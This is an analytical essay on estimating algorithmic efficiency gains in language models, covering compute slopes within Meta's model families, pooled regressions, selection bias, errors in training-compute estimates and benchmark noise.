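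Training data may also have contributed. Meta ended training with small amounts of high-quality code and mathematics. In an experiment, it added the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks at this stage, and the 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24.0% on one and 6.4% on the other, while the flagship's barely changed. Meta left benchmark training sets out of this stage for the released models, so the experiment doesn't measure how the stage affected their scores. But it shows that the same recipe can help a small model much more than a large one, which the family method assumes doesn't happen.

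It is also unclear which models Ho and colleagues used to estimate the slope. They count four models in each family, but Meta lists only three sizes of Llama 3.1. The fourth is presumably a variant or a closely related release. If it is an improved version of one of the smaller sizes, it would flatten the line further. Diminishing returns to compute at larger scales would also flatten the line, and the family data can't rule them out.

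### Model size and training tokens

Even a perfectly measured family slope may not be the slope that the definition of effective compute requires. A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model, to train on more text, or both, and effective compute presumably refers to compute that the developer divides sensibly between the two.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) examines how best to divide compute between model size and training tokens. Its best-known result is that, for the compute used to train Gopher, a large DeepMind model, the ideal model would have been four times smaller and trained on four times more tokens. The researchers then trained such a model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Their rule is to increase model size and tokens in equal proportion as compute grows.

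In all three families, Meta instead trained the different sizes within each family on nearly the same amount of text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLaMA* that they wanted models that were cheap to run, and they found that a model with 7 billion parameters kept improving even after a trillion tokens.

| Family | Tokens, smallest and largest model | Tokens per parameter, smallest and largest model | Ratio of largest to smallest training compute |
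|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.0 and 1.4 trillion | 149 and 21 | 14 |
| LLaMA 2 | 2.0 and 2.0 trillion | 286 and 29 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | about 15 and 15.6 trillion | about 1,900 and 39 | about 53 |

Within a family, then, $k$ mostly measures the benefit of training a larger model on the same text. The lines are too steep to measure the benefit of well-spent compute, because each starts at a model that is weaker than its compute allows and ends at one that is close to the best possible for its compute. The largest member of each family is fairly close to the Chinchilla ratio, and Meta describes the 405-billion-parameter model as about the right size for its budget. The smallest members are far from the ratio, and Meta could have got a better score with the same compute by training a somewhat larger model on less text.

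By this reasoning, the family slopes are too high and the efficiency gains too low. The error should be largest for Llama 3.1, whose smallest model is by far the furthest from the ratio. Yet Llama 3.1 has the lowest slope of the three. Its token counts therefore make its low slope harder to explain, because some other factor must have more than offset their effect.

The error has no simple correction because its size depends on how quickly extra tokens lose their value. The family data contain almost no variation in token counts from which to estimate that rate.

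### Two pooled regressions

Ho and colleagues also estimated $k$ from every model with a training compute estimate, which gave them far more data. They ran this pooled fit with and without a term for release date, and the two estimates are very different.

They fit capability to log compute alone, with no date term, and get $k=0.22$ (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24). They then track method quality over time. Among models that set records for method quality, it rises by 0.27 a year, which is an annual efficiency gain of 3.5× (2.6× to 4.8×). Among models that set capability records, it rises by 0.21 a year, a gain of 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×).

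With a date term, the equation is

$$C=k\ln F+m\,t+\text{constant},$$

where $t$ is the release date in years and $m$ is the yearly rise in capability at constant compute. The estimate of $m$ is 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46), and the efficiency gain $e^{m/k}$ is 20× a year (7× to 40×). Neither interval from the fit without a date overlaps with this one, although all of them use the same index and the same kind of compute data. (The estimates do cover somewhat different models, since the fit with a date term isn't restricted to record-setters.)

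Leaving out the date biases $k$ upward. Models with more compute also tend to be newer, so they benefit from better methods, and a fit with no date term counts that benefit as an effect of compute. If $\lambda$ is the average number of years by which release is later for each unit of log compute, the estimated slope tends toward

$$k+m\lambda.$$

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of this bias. A gain of 20× a year with $m=0.37$ implies a slope of about 0.12 in the fit with a date term. If both fits used roughly the same models, the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 implies that $\lambda$ is about 0.26, meaning that a model with 2.7 times the compute came out about three months later on average. That modest tendency is enough to move the estimate from 20× a year to about 3×. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the bias and its direction. If this were the only bias, $k$ would be at most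 0.22 and the efficiency gain at least 3.5×. But misreported compute can push the slope the other way.

The fit with a date term removes this bias but suffers from collinearity, meaning that log compute and date move together so closely that the data contain little information about their separate effects. If their correlation is $r$, the standard error of $k$ grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so it more than doubles at $r = 0.9$. Ho and colleagues think the correlation is likely quite strong and say that it makes the contributions hard to attribute.

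In the pooled data, however, the correlation may be only moderate. If compute across the whole sample grew about as fast as it did at the frontier, the value of $\lambda$ above implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would widen the interval by only a little more than a quarter. A moderate correlation is plausible because developers release small models all the time. The correlation must be much higher among models that set capability records, because each new one tends to be larger than the last.

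The more serious problem is that once the equation accounts for the date, only comparisons between large and small models released at about the same time can determine $k$. If the small models were trained with help from larger ones, or came from labs with unusually good methods, the estimated slope will be too low and the estimated efficiency gain too high. The implied slope of 0.12 is the same as the Llama 3.1 slope. This could be a coincidence, but help from larger models would explain both slopes.

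Another approach is to compare only models with about the same training compute. Ho and colleagues chose 19 reference levels of compute and measured how fast the best capability rose among models within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of each level. Each level had three to ten models. The median rise was about 0.4 index units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 1.6. This estimates the benefit of newer methods without using $k$, but converting it into a compute saving still requires dividing by $k$. With $k = 0.168$, the saving is about 11× a year. Small models with strong teachers can inflate this estimate too, since they count as rapid progress at constant compute.

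The 2024 study has a related difficulty. Its equation has two rates of improvement, one for parameters and one for data, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation on resampled data, the two rates moved in opposite directions, so their sum varied much less than either one and was positive in 95.2% of the resamples. Data can therefore give a fairly steady estimate of a total but not of its parts. This matters for compute and methods because we need to estimate one of the parts.

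### How labs choose their compute

More data would narrow the intervals of a pooled fit but would not remove the selection bias described in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025). Whitfill's argument is about the 2024 study, but he thinks it applies to almost every estimate from released models.

His starting point is that the 2024 equation makes efficiency depend only on the date. Taken literally, this means that all labs have equally good methods in a given year, so that Anthropic could not be ahead of xAI, or either of them ahead of a university. Whitfill adds a term $\varepsilon$ for how far a lab's methods are above or below the trend for that year. He then simplifies the equation by considering training data alone. With $L$ for the loss, $D$ for the number of training tokens and $Y$ for the year, it becomes

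$$\ln L=\ln B-\beta\ln D-\beta_y\,(Y-Y_0)-\beta\varepsilon.$$

The rate of progress is $g=\beta_y/\beta$. Researchers can observe $L$, $D$ and $Y$ but not $\varepsilon$.

Labs run small experiments, learn how good their methods are, and then decide how large a training run to pay for, so $D$ and $\varepsilon$ can be correlated. Suppose the labs with the most data also have the best methods. Part of their lower loss is due to better methods, but the regression attributes all of it to data. The estimate of $\beta$ is then too high, and dividing by it makes the estimated rate of progress too low.

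Whitfill's theorem gives the general rule that the bias in the estimated rate of progress has the opposite sign to the covariance between $\ln D$ and $\varepsilon$. The rule requires that datasets grow over time, more data helps, methods improve, and the covariance is not too strongly negative.

The formulas in his proof also give the size of the bias. Let $\gamma$ be the yearly growth of $\ln D$, and let $u$ be the covariance divided by the variance that $\ln D$ still has after removing its trend over time. In large samples the estimates $\hat\beta$ and $\hat g$ satisfy

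$$\hat\beta=\beta(1+u),\qquad \hat g+\gamma=\frac{g+\gamma}{1+u}.$$

The sum $g+\gamma$ is the growth of "effective data", the counterpart of effective compute. If the estimated slope is off by a factor of $1+u$, the estimate of the whole sum is off by the same factor, and all of the error is in $\hat g$ because $\gamma$ is known. The formula also implies that collinearity increases the bias from selection. When data growth follows the calendar more closely, less variance remains after removing the trend, so a given covariance produces more bias.

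Whitfill then tested the theorem on simulated results, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress to 45% a year and varied the correlation between methods and data, running 1,000 simulations at each value. The estimated rate was 16.5% at a correlation of +0.5 and 93% at −0.5. Using the formula, we calculate that these estimates correspond to a data exponent only about 25% too high or too low. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed methods vary between labs.

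The sign of the correlation is uncertain. It could be positive, because firms with large datasets may also have engineering teams that are good at everything. Whitfill also describes a case in which it would be negative. If Anthropic's methods were good enough to beat xAI with a modest amount of data, and Anthropic only cared about having the leading model, it would have no reason to use more data. Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger may have changed over the years.

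### The factor of nine

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the 2024 study overstates progress. Experiments that hold methods constant put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while the study estimates 0.04. If the true value is 0.37 and nothing else changes, the study overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Nearly all progress in the study's central estimates comes from better use of data, so the correction would reduce the headline estimate from 2.7× a year to about 1.2×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites the argument as a reason the estimated rate of progress could fall by about an order of magnitude.

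Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, and his formulas suggest that selection cannot account for the whole gap. To lower the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, $u$ would have to be about −0.89. A lab with ten times as much data as its contemporaries would then have to be about eight times worse at using each token, which is hard to believe. Selection this strong would also mean that methods got worse. The study's estimate of $g$ for data is about 0.9 a year. With $u=-0.89$, the true rate would be positive only if training datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year, but the simulation results imply that they grew roughly 2.5-fold a year. A smaller negative correlation is possible and would still matter, but most of the gap must have another cause.

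In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues proposed an explanation other than selection for a low exponent estimate. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between roughly $4\times10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. The Chinchilla scaling law and an older one with a much smaller exponent have similar slopes in that range and diverge only outside it. It is therefore hard to tell the two exponents apart with these data, and a low estimate need not indicate selection.

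Ho and colleagues also considered a possible explanation involving the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes. The experimental exponent describes how fast the rest of the loss falls. The study's main equation has no irreducible term, so its exponent applies to the whole loss and should be smaller. They give this explanation little weight because the exponents were very similar when they added the term. But they report that they could not estimate the term well from their data, which makes the test weaker evidence against the explanation.

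Model families avoid the part of Whitfill's problem that comes from differences between labs. All sizes of LLaMA 2 share Meta's methods, so $\varepsilon$ is roughly the same for each of them and has little influence on the slope. This no longer holds if the developer gives the smaller models extra help, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Model families also help only with estimating $k$. A slope from Meta's models may not apply to other developers, and the trend in method quality is still estimated from models whose developers chose their own compute. Pooled regressions can partly correct for differences between labs by including a separate term for each developer, as Mertens and colleagues do. This term removes lasting differences but not temporary leads.

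### Random assignment and instruments

Whitfill suggests two ways around the problem. One is to run experiments that assign compute or methods at random. Researchers would train models with an older recipe and a newer one, each at several compute budgets chosen in advance. The budget would then not depend on how promising the recipe looked, so $\varepsilon$ and compute would be unrelated. The slope within each recipe would give $k$, and the gap between the recipes would give the efficiency gain at each budget.

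*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* comes fairly close to this design at a small scale. Its experiments compare transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with LSTMs, an older kind of network, and also remove newer components one at a time. The individual gains multiply to 21.7×, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×, so multiplying separately measured gains can overstate their combined effect. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023 and combined with estimates from other work, the results give a total gain of 3,360× since 2012 (about 2.1× a year), compared with the 2024 study's total of 22,000×.

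Gundlach and his coauthors use these results to argue that some apparent progress over time may come from growth in compute. In their reconstruction, 88% of the gain (in logarithms) comes from two changes whose benefit increases with compute. Compute budgets grew steadily, by about 4.1× a year for notable models, so the gains from those two changes would also have grown steadily, even without new inventions. In a regression, this growth would appear as progress over time. If they are right, no value of $k$ cleanly separates the contributions of compute and methods to past progress.

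This experiment extrapolates a long way from models that are tiny by current standards. Its result also depends on how well the researchers tuned the older networks, since a badly tuned baseline makes newer methods look better. It doesn't test improvements in training data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates the gain at about 1.6× a year with data and model size held constant, which also excludes the effect of better data.

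Researchers don't need the slope when people keep retraining models to reach the same target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The training time needed to match its loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This is good evidence of catch-up progress at one small scale, but it can't establish the rate for models that use millions of times more compute.

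Random assignment would be extremely expensive at the frontier. The largest Llama 3.1 model took $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and no company is likely to use that much compute on an outdated recipe just to get a cleaner estimate. But companies do train series of smaller models to predict how a large one will perform, and Meta describes doing this to choose its training data. Such results for both old and new recipes would help a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside labs first among the unknowns that company data could help settle.

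The other solution is an instrument, an outside event that changes how much compute a lab uses without affecting the quality of its methods. The ratio of the resulting change in capability to the change in compute would give $k$. Whitfill names no candidate. A late delivery of chips might qualify, if it forced a lab to shrink a training run after it had settled on its methods. Export controls on chips would be a poor choice, because a lab that expects to be short of compute has a strong reason to improve its methods. Even a good instrument would probably affect only a few frontier training runs, so the estimate of $k$ might be unbiased but very imprecise.

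## Errors in estimates of training compute

Researchers need to know how much compute was used to train each model, whether they use model families, a pooled regression or a falling compute record. Developers of open models usually publish enough to calculate it, but developers of closed models usually don't, so outsiders have to estimate it. Errors in these estimates affect the estimated efficiency gain in different ways.

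### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of AI models, describes two main methods. The preferred one counts operations. For a transformer language model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens (counting repeats), training compute is roughly

$$F\approx 6ND.$$

Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, $N$ includes only the active parameters.

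The other method starts from the hardware:

$$F\approx \text{chips}\times\text{time}\times\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilization}.$$

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve, typically 30–50% in large training runs. OpenAI said that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization, which gives $8.1\times10^{21}$ FLOP. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be $1.35\times10^{22}$ FLOP.

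When a developer publishes all the details, the two methods give similar estimates. For the largest LLaMA 2 model, Epoch AI estimates $8.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP from the parameter count and number of training tokens, and $7.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP from chip hours, a difference of about 9%.

Outsiders often have to estimate the training compute of closed models from indirect evidence. A model's price and speed give some idea of its size, since a model with fewer active parameters is cheaper and faster to run. But prices include an unknown markup, and neither price nor speed shows how many tokens the model was trained on. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

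Mertens and colleagues took estimates of parameter and token counts for 16 closed models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. These estimates put GPT-4.5's training compute at $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, about a hundred times that of the largest Llama 3.1 model. In their regression, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high, the contribution of compute to progress at the frontier falls from 2.9 log-odds to about 2.1, out of a total improvement of 2.5. GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression would predict from its estimated compute, date and developer, which could mean that the compute estimate is too high or that the model was inefficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and still found that compute was the main source of frontier progress.

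### The circularity of estimates from benchmark scores

When Epoch AI has almost no other information about a closed model, it can estimate the model's training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known training compute, then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate less erratic. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI compared only with models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

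This is a reasonable way to get a rough idea of a model's size, but the result is useless for measuring efficiency. Suppose the comparison models have compute slope $k$ and method quality $b_0$. A closed model with capability $C$ then gets the estimate

$$\ln\hat F=\frac{C-b_0}{k}.$$

This is the formula for effective compute, with the comparison models as the reference. The procedure therefore estimates effective compute, but the database would record the estimate as training compute. If we calculate the closed model's method quality from this figure, we get $C-k\ln\hat F=b_0$, however good its methods were.

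For example, suppose a developer uses $10^{25}$ FLOP and methods four times as efficient as those of the comparison models. The estimate would be $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which hides the fourfold efficiency gain. Enough entries like this would pull a benchmark fit toward showing no progress in efficiency. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such entries from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and a field in the database records the estimation method so that users can find them.

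### Confidence grades and missing figures

Epoch AI gives most entries one of three confidence grades, each of which stands for a 90% interval.

| Grade | 90% interval | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3× either way | 0.3 | Published figures, or full hardware details with assumed utilization |
| Likely | Within 10× | 0.6 | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the arithmetic precision |
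| Speculative | Within 31× | 0.9 | Plausible ranges for training time and hardware |

The conversion to standard deviations assumes log-normal errors. Epoch AI adds that some Speculative figures may be based on leaks or benchmark scores, and that some developers disclose only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

The grade describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so it can overstate the error in compute, as it certainly does for models like LLaMA 2. But if the compute estimates for two models have errors as large as the Confident grade allows, the 90% interval for the ratio of their compute extends about a factor of 5 in either direction. That is close to a year of efficiency gains by many published estimates.

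Many models have no training compute estimate at all. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database had one for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. The database covers AI models of every kind since 1950, and the gaps are larger among recent, highly capable language models. Scher's data from December 2025 give a rough idea of these gaps. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For models scoring at least 45, he had 46 prices but only 17 compute estimates of any grade. For models scoring at least 60, he had 15 prices and five compute estimates, so at least two-thirds of those priced models had no compute estimate.

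### Constant and growing errors

If every compute figure is wrong by the same factor, the error cancels out of the growth rate. Assuming 40% utilization when it is actually 30% makes every hardware-based figure a third too high but doesn't change the ratio between any two of them. The compute slope also stays the same, because all the points move sideways by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. But a constant error in closed models alone doesn't cancel if their share of the sample changes, and it distorts the slope if they are larger than the open ones.

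An error that grows over time biases the estimated growth rate of efficiency. Suppose the recorded figures miss a growing share of training compute, so the ratio of true to recorded compute rises by a factor of $e^{d}$ each year. Any method that compares recorded compute over time then overstates the annual efficiency gain by the same factor. The estimate of total growth in effective compute is still correct if the slope is correct, because effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, and the two errors cancel.

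Post-training is the clearest candidate for such an error. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts post-training compute at about 1% of pre-training compute (the compute for the main training run on text) for most language models until around September 2024. Developers then found ways to use much more of it to train reasoning models, and by one estimate they could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months. Suppose instead that post-training compute takes a year to grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute, and the database omits it. Recorded compute growth for that year is then too low by a factor of two, so a true efficiency gain of 6× appears as 12×. If post-training compute then stays at 100% of pre-training compute, the error is constant and no longer biases the growth rate.

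The effect on existing estimates is probably smaller. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of models in his data, though he names Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as an exception. Mertens and colleagues found that adding fine-tuning tokens made little difference for the models where they had both figures, but they excluded reasoning models. Neither result is much help with newer models. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out its growth.

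Distillation and synthetic data (training text written by another model) cause a similar problem because, as Ho points out, researchers typically leave out the larger model's compute. This error would be mostly constant if developers relied on larger models to the same extent every year, but Ho and colleagues think a wide range of recent models probably used synthetic data.

Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of their main analysis. However, developers often don't disclose distillation, and it can affect even the models that set capability records. They give the example of OpenAI's o3, which may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. They also had no way to tell how much synthetic data each developer used, or how much should disqualify a model.

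Leaving out the larger model's compute may not be an error. Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up progress, since developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. That seems right, but the argument doesn't apply at the capability frontier, where somebody has to train the larger model first. Even there, it isn't obvious how to divide the larger model's compute among the many models distilled from it.

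Training compute by definition covers only the final run, so it excludes experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI found that final runs account for a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If developers run more and more experiments to make each final run efficient, the measured efficiency gain can be accurate even though the total compute needed to develop a model falls much more slowly than the compute needed for the final run.

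### How random error inflates the efficiency gain

Random errors in estimates of training compute flatten the fitted slope in a regression on compute, even if the errors average to zero.

To see how much this matters, take the pooled regression with a date term,

$$C=k\,x+m\,t+\text{constant},\qquad x=\ln F.$$

Let $x$ rise by $\gamma$ a year on average, and let $s^2$ be the variance of individual models around that trend. The database records $x+\eta$, where the error $\eta$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to the model's true compute, release date or method quality.

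Once the regression accounts for the date, it can estimate the slope only from the scatter around the trend. The recorded scatter has variance $s^2+\sigma^2$, but only the $s^2$ part has anything to do with capability. In a large sample, the estimated slope is therefore

$$\hat k=\lambda k,\qquad \lambda=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of date-adjusted variance in log compute that is real rather than estimation error. (It is unrelated to the earlier $\lambda$, the average delay in release.) *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for a regression on one variable, where statisticians call the effect attenuation bias.

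The errors don't change how fast capability rises over time, and the regression still has to reproduce that rise. Its estimates satisfy

$$\hat k\gamma+\hat m=k\gamma+m.$$

Since $\hat k$ is too small, $\hat m$ has to be too large, so the regression credits the date with progress that came from compute. Dividing both sides by $\hat k=\lambda k$ gives

$$\frac{\hat m}{\hat k}+\gamma=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{m}{k}+\gamma\right).$$

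The left side is the estimated log growth of effective compute, and the bracket on the right is the true log growth, so the estimate is the true value divided by $\lambda$. All of the excess is in the efficiency part, because the errors leave $\gamma$ unchanged.

For an example, take Ho and colleagues' family-based figures as the truth. Effective compute then grows by 3.27 a year in logarithms, of which 1.51 is training compute (4.5×) and the rest is an efficiency gain of about 6×. Suppose that models released at about the same time have a real spread of 0.7 orders of magnitude in compute, and that the typical error is 0.5. Then

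$$\lambda=\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.5^2}=0.66.$$

The estimated total is $3.27/0.66$, or about 4.94. Subtracting 1.51 leaves 3.43, and the efficiency gain appears to be about 31× a year.

| Typical error (orders of magnitude) | $\lambda$ | Apparent gain per year when the true gain is 6× |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 6.3× |
| 0.3 (Confident) | 0.84 | 11× |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 31× |
| 0.6 (Likely) | 0.58 | 65× |
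| 0.9 (Speculative) | 0.38 | about 1,300× |

No real dataset consists entirely of Speculative figures, and many Confident ones are more accurate than their grade implies. The result also depends on the real spread, and 0.7 is only an illustration. With a real spread of 1.0 and the same error of 0.5, the apparent gain is 13×. A spread that wide is possible. In Mertens and colleagues' data, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 orders of magnitude if the distribution is log-normal. But that figure includes errors and growth over time, so the real spread at a given date must be smaller.

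Adding data on more models doesn't remove the bias. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) makes this point about attenuation in general and notes that attenuation depends only on errors in the input, which here is training compute. Random errors in the capability index would make the slope less precise but wouldn't flatten it.

The result is a special case of Whitfill's selection formula. Overstating a model's compute makes its methods look worse than they are, and understating it makes them look better. Random error in recorded compute therefore creates an artificial negative correlation between compute and method quality. This always raises the estimate, whereas genuine selection could raise or lower it.

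Analysts who know little about a model often record the average for comparable models. This can avoid flattening the slope, because the error is then unrelated to the recorded figure rather than to the true one. Epoch AI fills in some missing details by comparison with similar models, so its errors are probably a mixture of the two kinds, and the table above is closer to a worst case for each error size.

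Attenuation would help explain why published methods disagree. Ho and colleagues estimate growth of about 6× a year from model families, for which the developers published parameter and token counts, and 20× from the pooled regression with a date term, which includes models whose compute is much less certain. A $\lambda$ of 0.73 would account for the whole difference. If the real spread is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a typical error of 0.43 would produce that $\lambda$, and an error of that size lies between the Confident and Likely grades.

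Random error in the compute estimates is plausible in size and would shift the slope in the right direction, but this doesn't prove that it is the cause. Small models that learned from larger ones would also flatten the slope. One test would be to refit the regression using only models with published parameter and token counts. If random error is the cause, the slope should rise from the implied 0.12 toward 0.168. If the slope doesn't change, learning from larger models becomes the better explanation.

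### Why low-compute records favor underestimates

Methods that follow the model with the lowest compute at each capability level don't need a slope, but they are more likely to count a model as a record if its compute is underestimated. A model whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the analysis, unless it was the first to reach that level.

Suppose ten equally capable models all used the same amount of compute, and the estimates of that compute have random errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The lowest of the ten estimates will on average be 2.9× too low, or 5.9× too low if the errors are 0.5 orders of magnitude. The estimate for the first model has no such bias, because that model is chosen by date, whatever its estimated compute. If the other nine are released within a year, the compute needed for that capability will appear to fall by 2.9× or 5.9× even though there was no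 progress.

Ho and colleagues' trend among models with record method quality has the same weakness. With $k=0.168$, a threefold underestimate of a model's compute raises its apparent method quality by 0.18. Method quality rises by about 0.30 a year at the capability frontier, so the error equals about seven months of progress.

This is how wrong database entries led to Scher's early rates of around 200× a year. He checked some of the models that most affected his trend lines and corrected their compute estimates by hand. This removes the worst mistakes, but models with smaller underestimates can still set records. To limit the influence of any one model, he gave more weight to capability levels with many record-setting models.

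He also repeated the analysis with different confidence grades.

| Compute estimates included | Weighted mean, per year | Median, per year | Models scoring at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident only | 47× | 13× | 61 |
| Confident and Likely (main analysis) | 57× | 16× | 80 |
| All | 55× | 70× | 89 |

Restricting the data to Confident estimates lowers both averages only slightly. This is fairly good evidence that the least certain compute figures are not why Scher's rates are so high. It is weaker evidence about errors in the Confident estimates themselves, which can still be as large as 3×.

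Results for individual capability levels are much less stable than the averages. At a score of 10, the annual reduction falls from 70× in the main analysis to 1.15× with Confident estimates only. At a score of 20, it rises from 8.6× to 40×. The averages are more stable partly because such changes offset each other.

The median with all estimates is 70× because the Speculative figures add Grok 4, which starts the series at the four highest levels. Models trained with less compute matched it within weeks, so the fitted lines imply that the compute needed to reach those levels falls by a factor of more than a hundred million a year. Those levels count fully in the median, but Scher gives them no weight in his weighted mean, which therefore hardly changes.

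### What GPT-5 does to the trend

An estimate of growth can depend heavily on one closed model, such as GPT-5. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with an estimated fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times, in a year. If each compute estimate were off by as much as the Confident grade allows, the 90% interval for the difference in compute would run from almost none to about 25×. The comparison can't establish that compute requirements fell at all during that month.

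GPT-5 also breaks a pattern that outsiders might have used to guess its training compute. OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100× with each whole-number generation of GPT, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Its explanation is that reasoning training let OpenAI get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly, and applying these methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time, experiments and data.

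We can use the capability index to estimate how much the assumed training compute matters. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above GPT-4 and was released about 2.4 years later. With $k=0.168$, the natural log of effective compute grew by $1.05/0.168=6.25$, which is a factor of about 520. Dividing that factor by the growth in training compute gives the efficiency gain.

| GPT-5's training compute, relative to GPT-4 | Implied efficiency gain per year |
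|---|---|
| 3× | 8.6× |
| 10× | 5.2× |
| 100× | 2.0× |

An analyst who assumed the usual 100× would conclude that efficiency doubles each year. The low end of the table may be more accurate, since Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The largest training runs grew 5× a year over the same period, but the largest models were often not the most capable. Applying the growth rate of the largest runs to models that set capability records would therefore underestimate the efficiency gain.

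Comparing just two models exaggerates the problem, because a trend line fitted to all the models that set capability records would move less. But GPT-5 is the last of those models in that dataset, and a point at the end of a trend line affects its slope more than one in the middle.

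## Benchmark noise, contamination and training for the test

Errors in benchmark scores affect the growth estimate differently depending on whether they grow over time. Random errors scatter models around the trend, which makes its slope less certain but doesn't push it in a particular direction. Inflation, meaning that scores overstate what models can do, cancels out if it is constant, as a constant error in compute does. But if inflation grows by $\delta$ index units a year, the index rises too fast by $\delta$, and the estimated yearly growth of effective compute is too high by a factor of

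$$e^{\delta/k},$$

where $k$ is the compute slope. The whole error ends up in the efficiency part, because the growth of training compute doesn't depend on scores. With $k=0.168$, inflation that grows by 0.1 units a year makes the efficiency gain look 1.8 times as large as it is.

### Noise in a single score

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have included, and a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Wang (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so two models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many attempts reduces the required gap to 2–4 points, but Ho and colleagues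 had only overall scores for many of their benchmarks.

The resulting error in the capability index depends on where the score falls on the S-shaped curve. For a benchmark with $N$ questions and slope $\alpha$, dividing the standard error of a score $p$ by the steepness of the curve at that point gives

$$\text{SE}(C)\approx\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

With 164 questions and a slope of 3, the standard error is 0.05 index units at a score of 50%, 0.12 at 95% and 0.26 at 99%. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, these errors are equal to about one month, two and a half months, and almost six months of progress. The error also grows as scores approach 0%. An index that combines many benchmarks can average out much of this noise if enough of them are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

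Differences in test conditions add to the noise. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research which found that reordering the answer options on MMLU can lower accuracy by up to 13%. If conditions vary haphazardly between models, the effect is random. But when Ho and colleagues had scores from several settings, they kept the highest. If five settings are equally good, the highest of their noisy scores is on average 1.2 standard errors too high, so this rule would inflate newer models' scores more if evaluators tried more settings on them. Part of the difference between settings is real, since a model may do better when it has longer to reason.

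Wrong answer keys mostly make progress look slower than it is, because they cap scores. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys and models always lose those points. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly then scores 85.5%, and one that answers 98% correctly scores 93.1%. In log-odds, the measured improvement is about half the true one. Harder benchmarks can make up for this if their keys are more accurate.

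### Noise in the capability index

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for almost every model in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), calculated by refitting the index to 500 random resamples of the data. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, OpenAI's o1-mini scores 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The frontier rises about 14 points a year, so this interval spans a little over four months of progress. The interval for Claude Fable 5, the latest model to set a record in the data, spans five and a half months.

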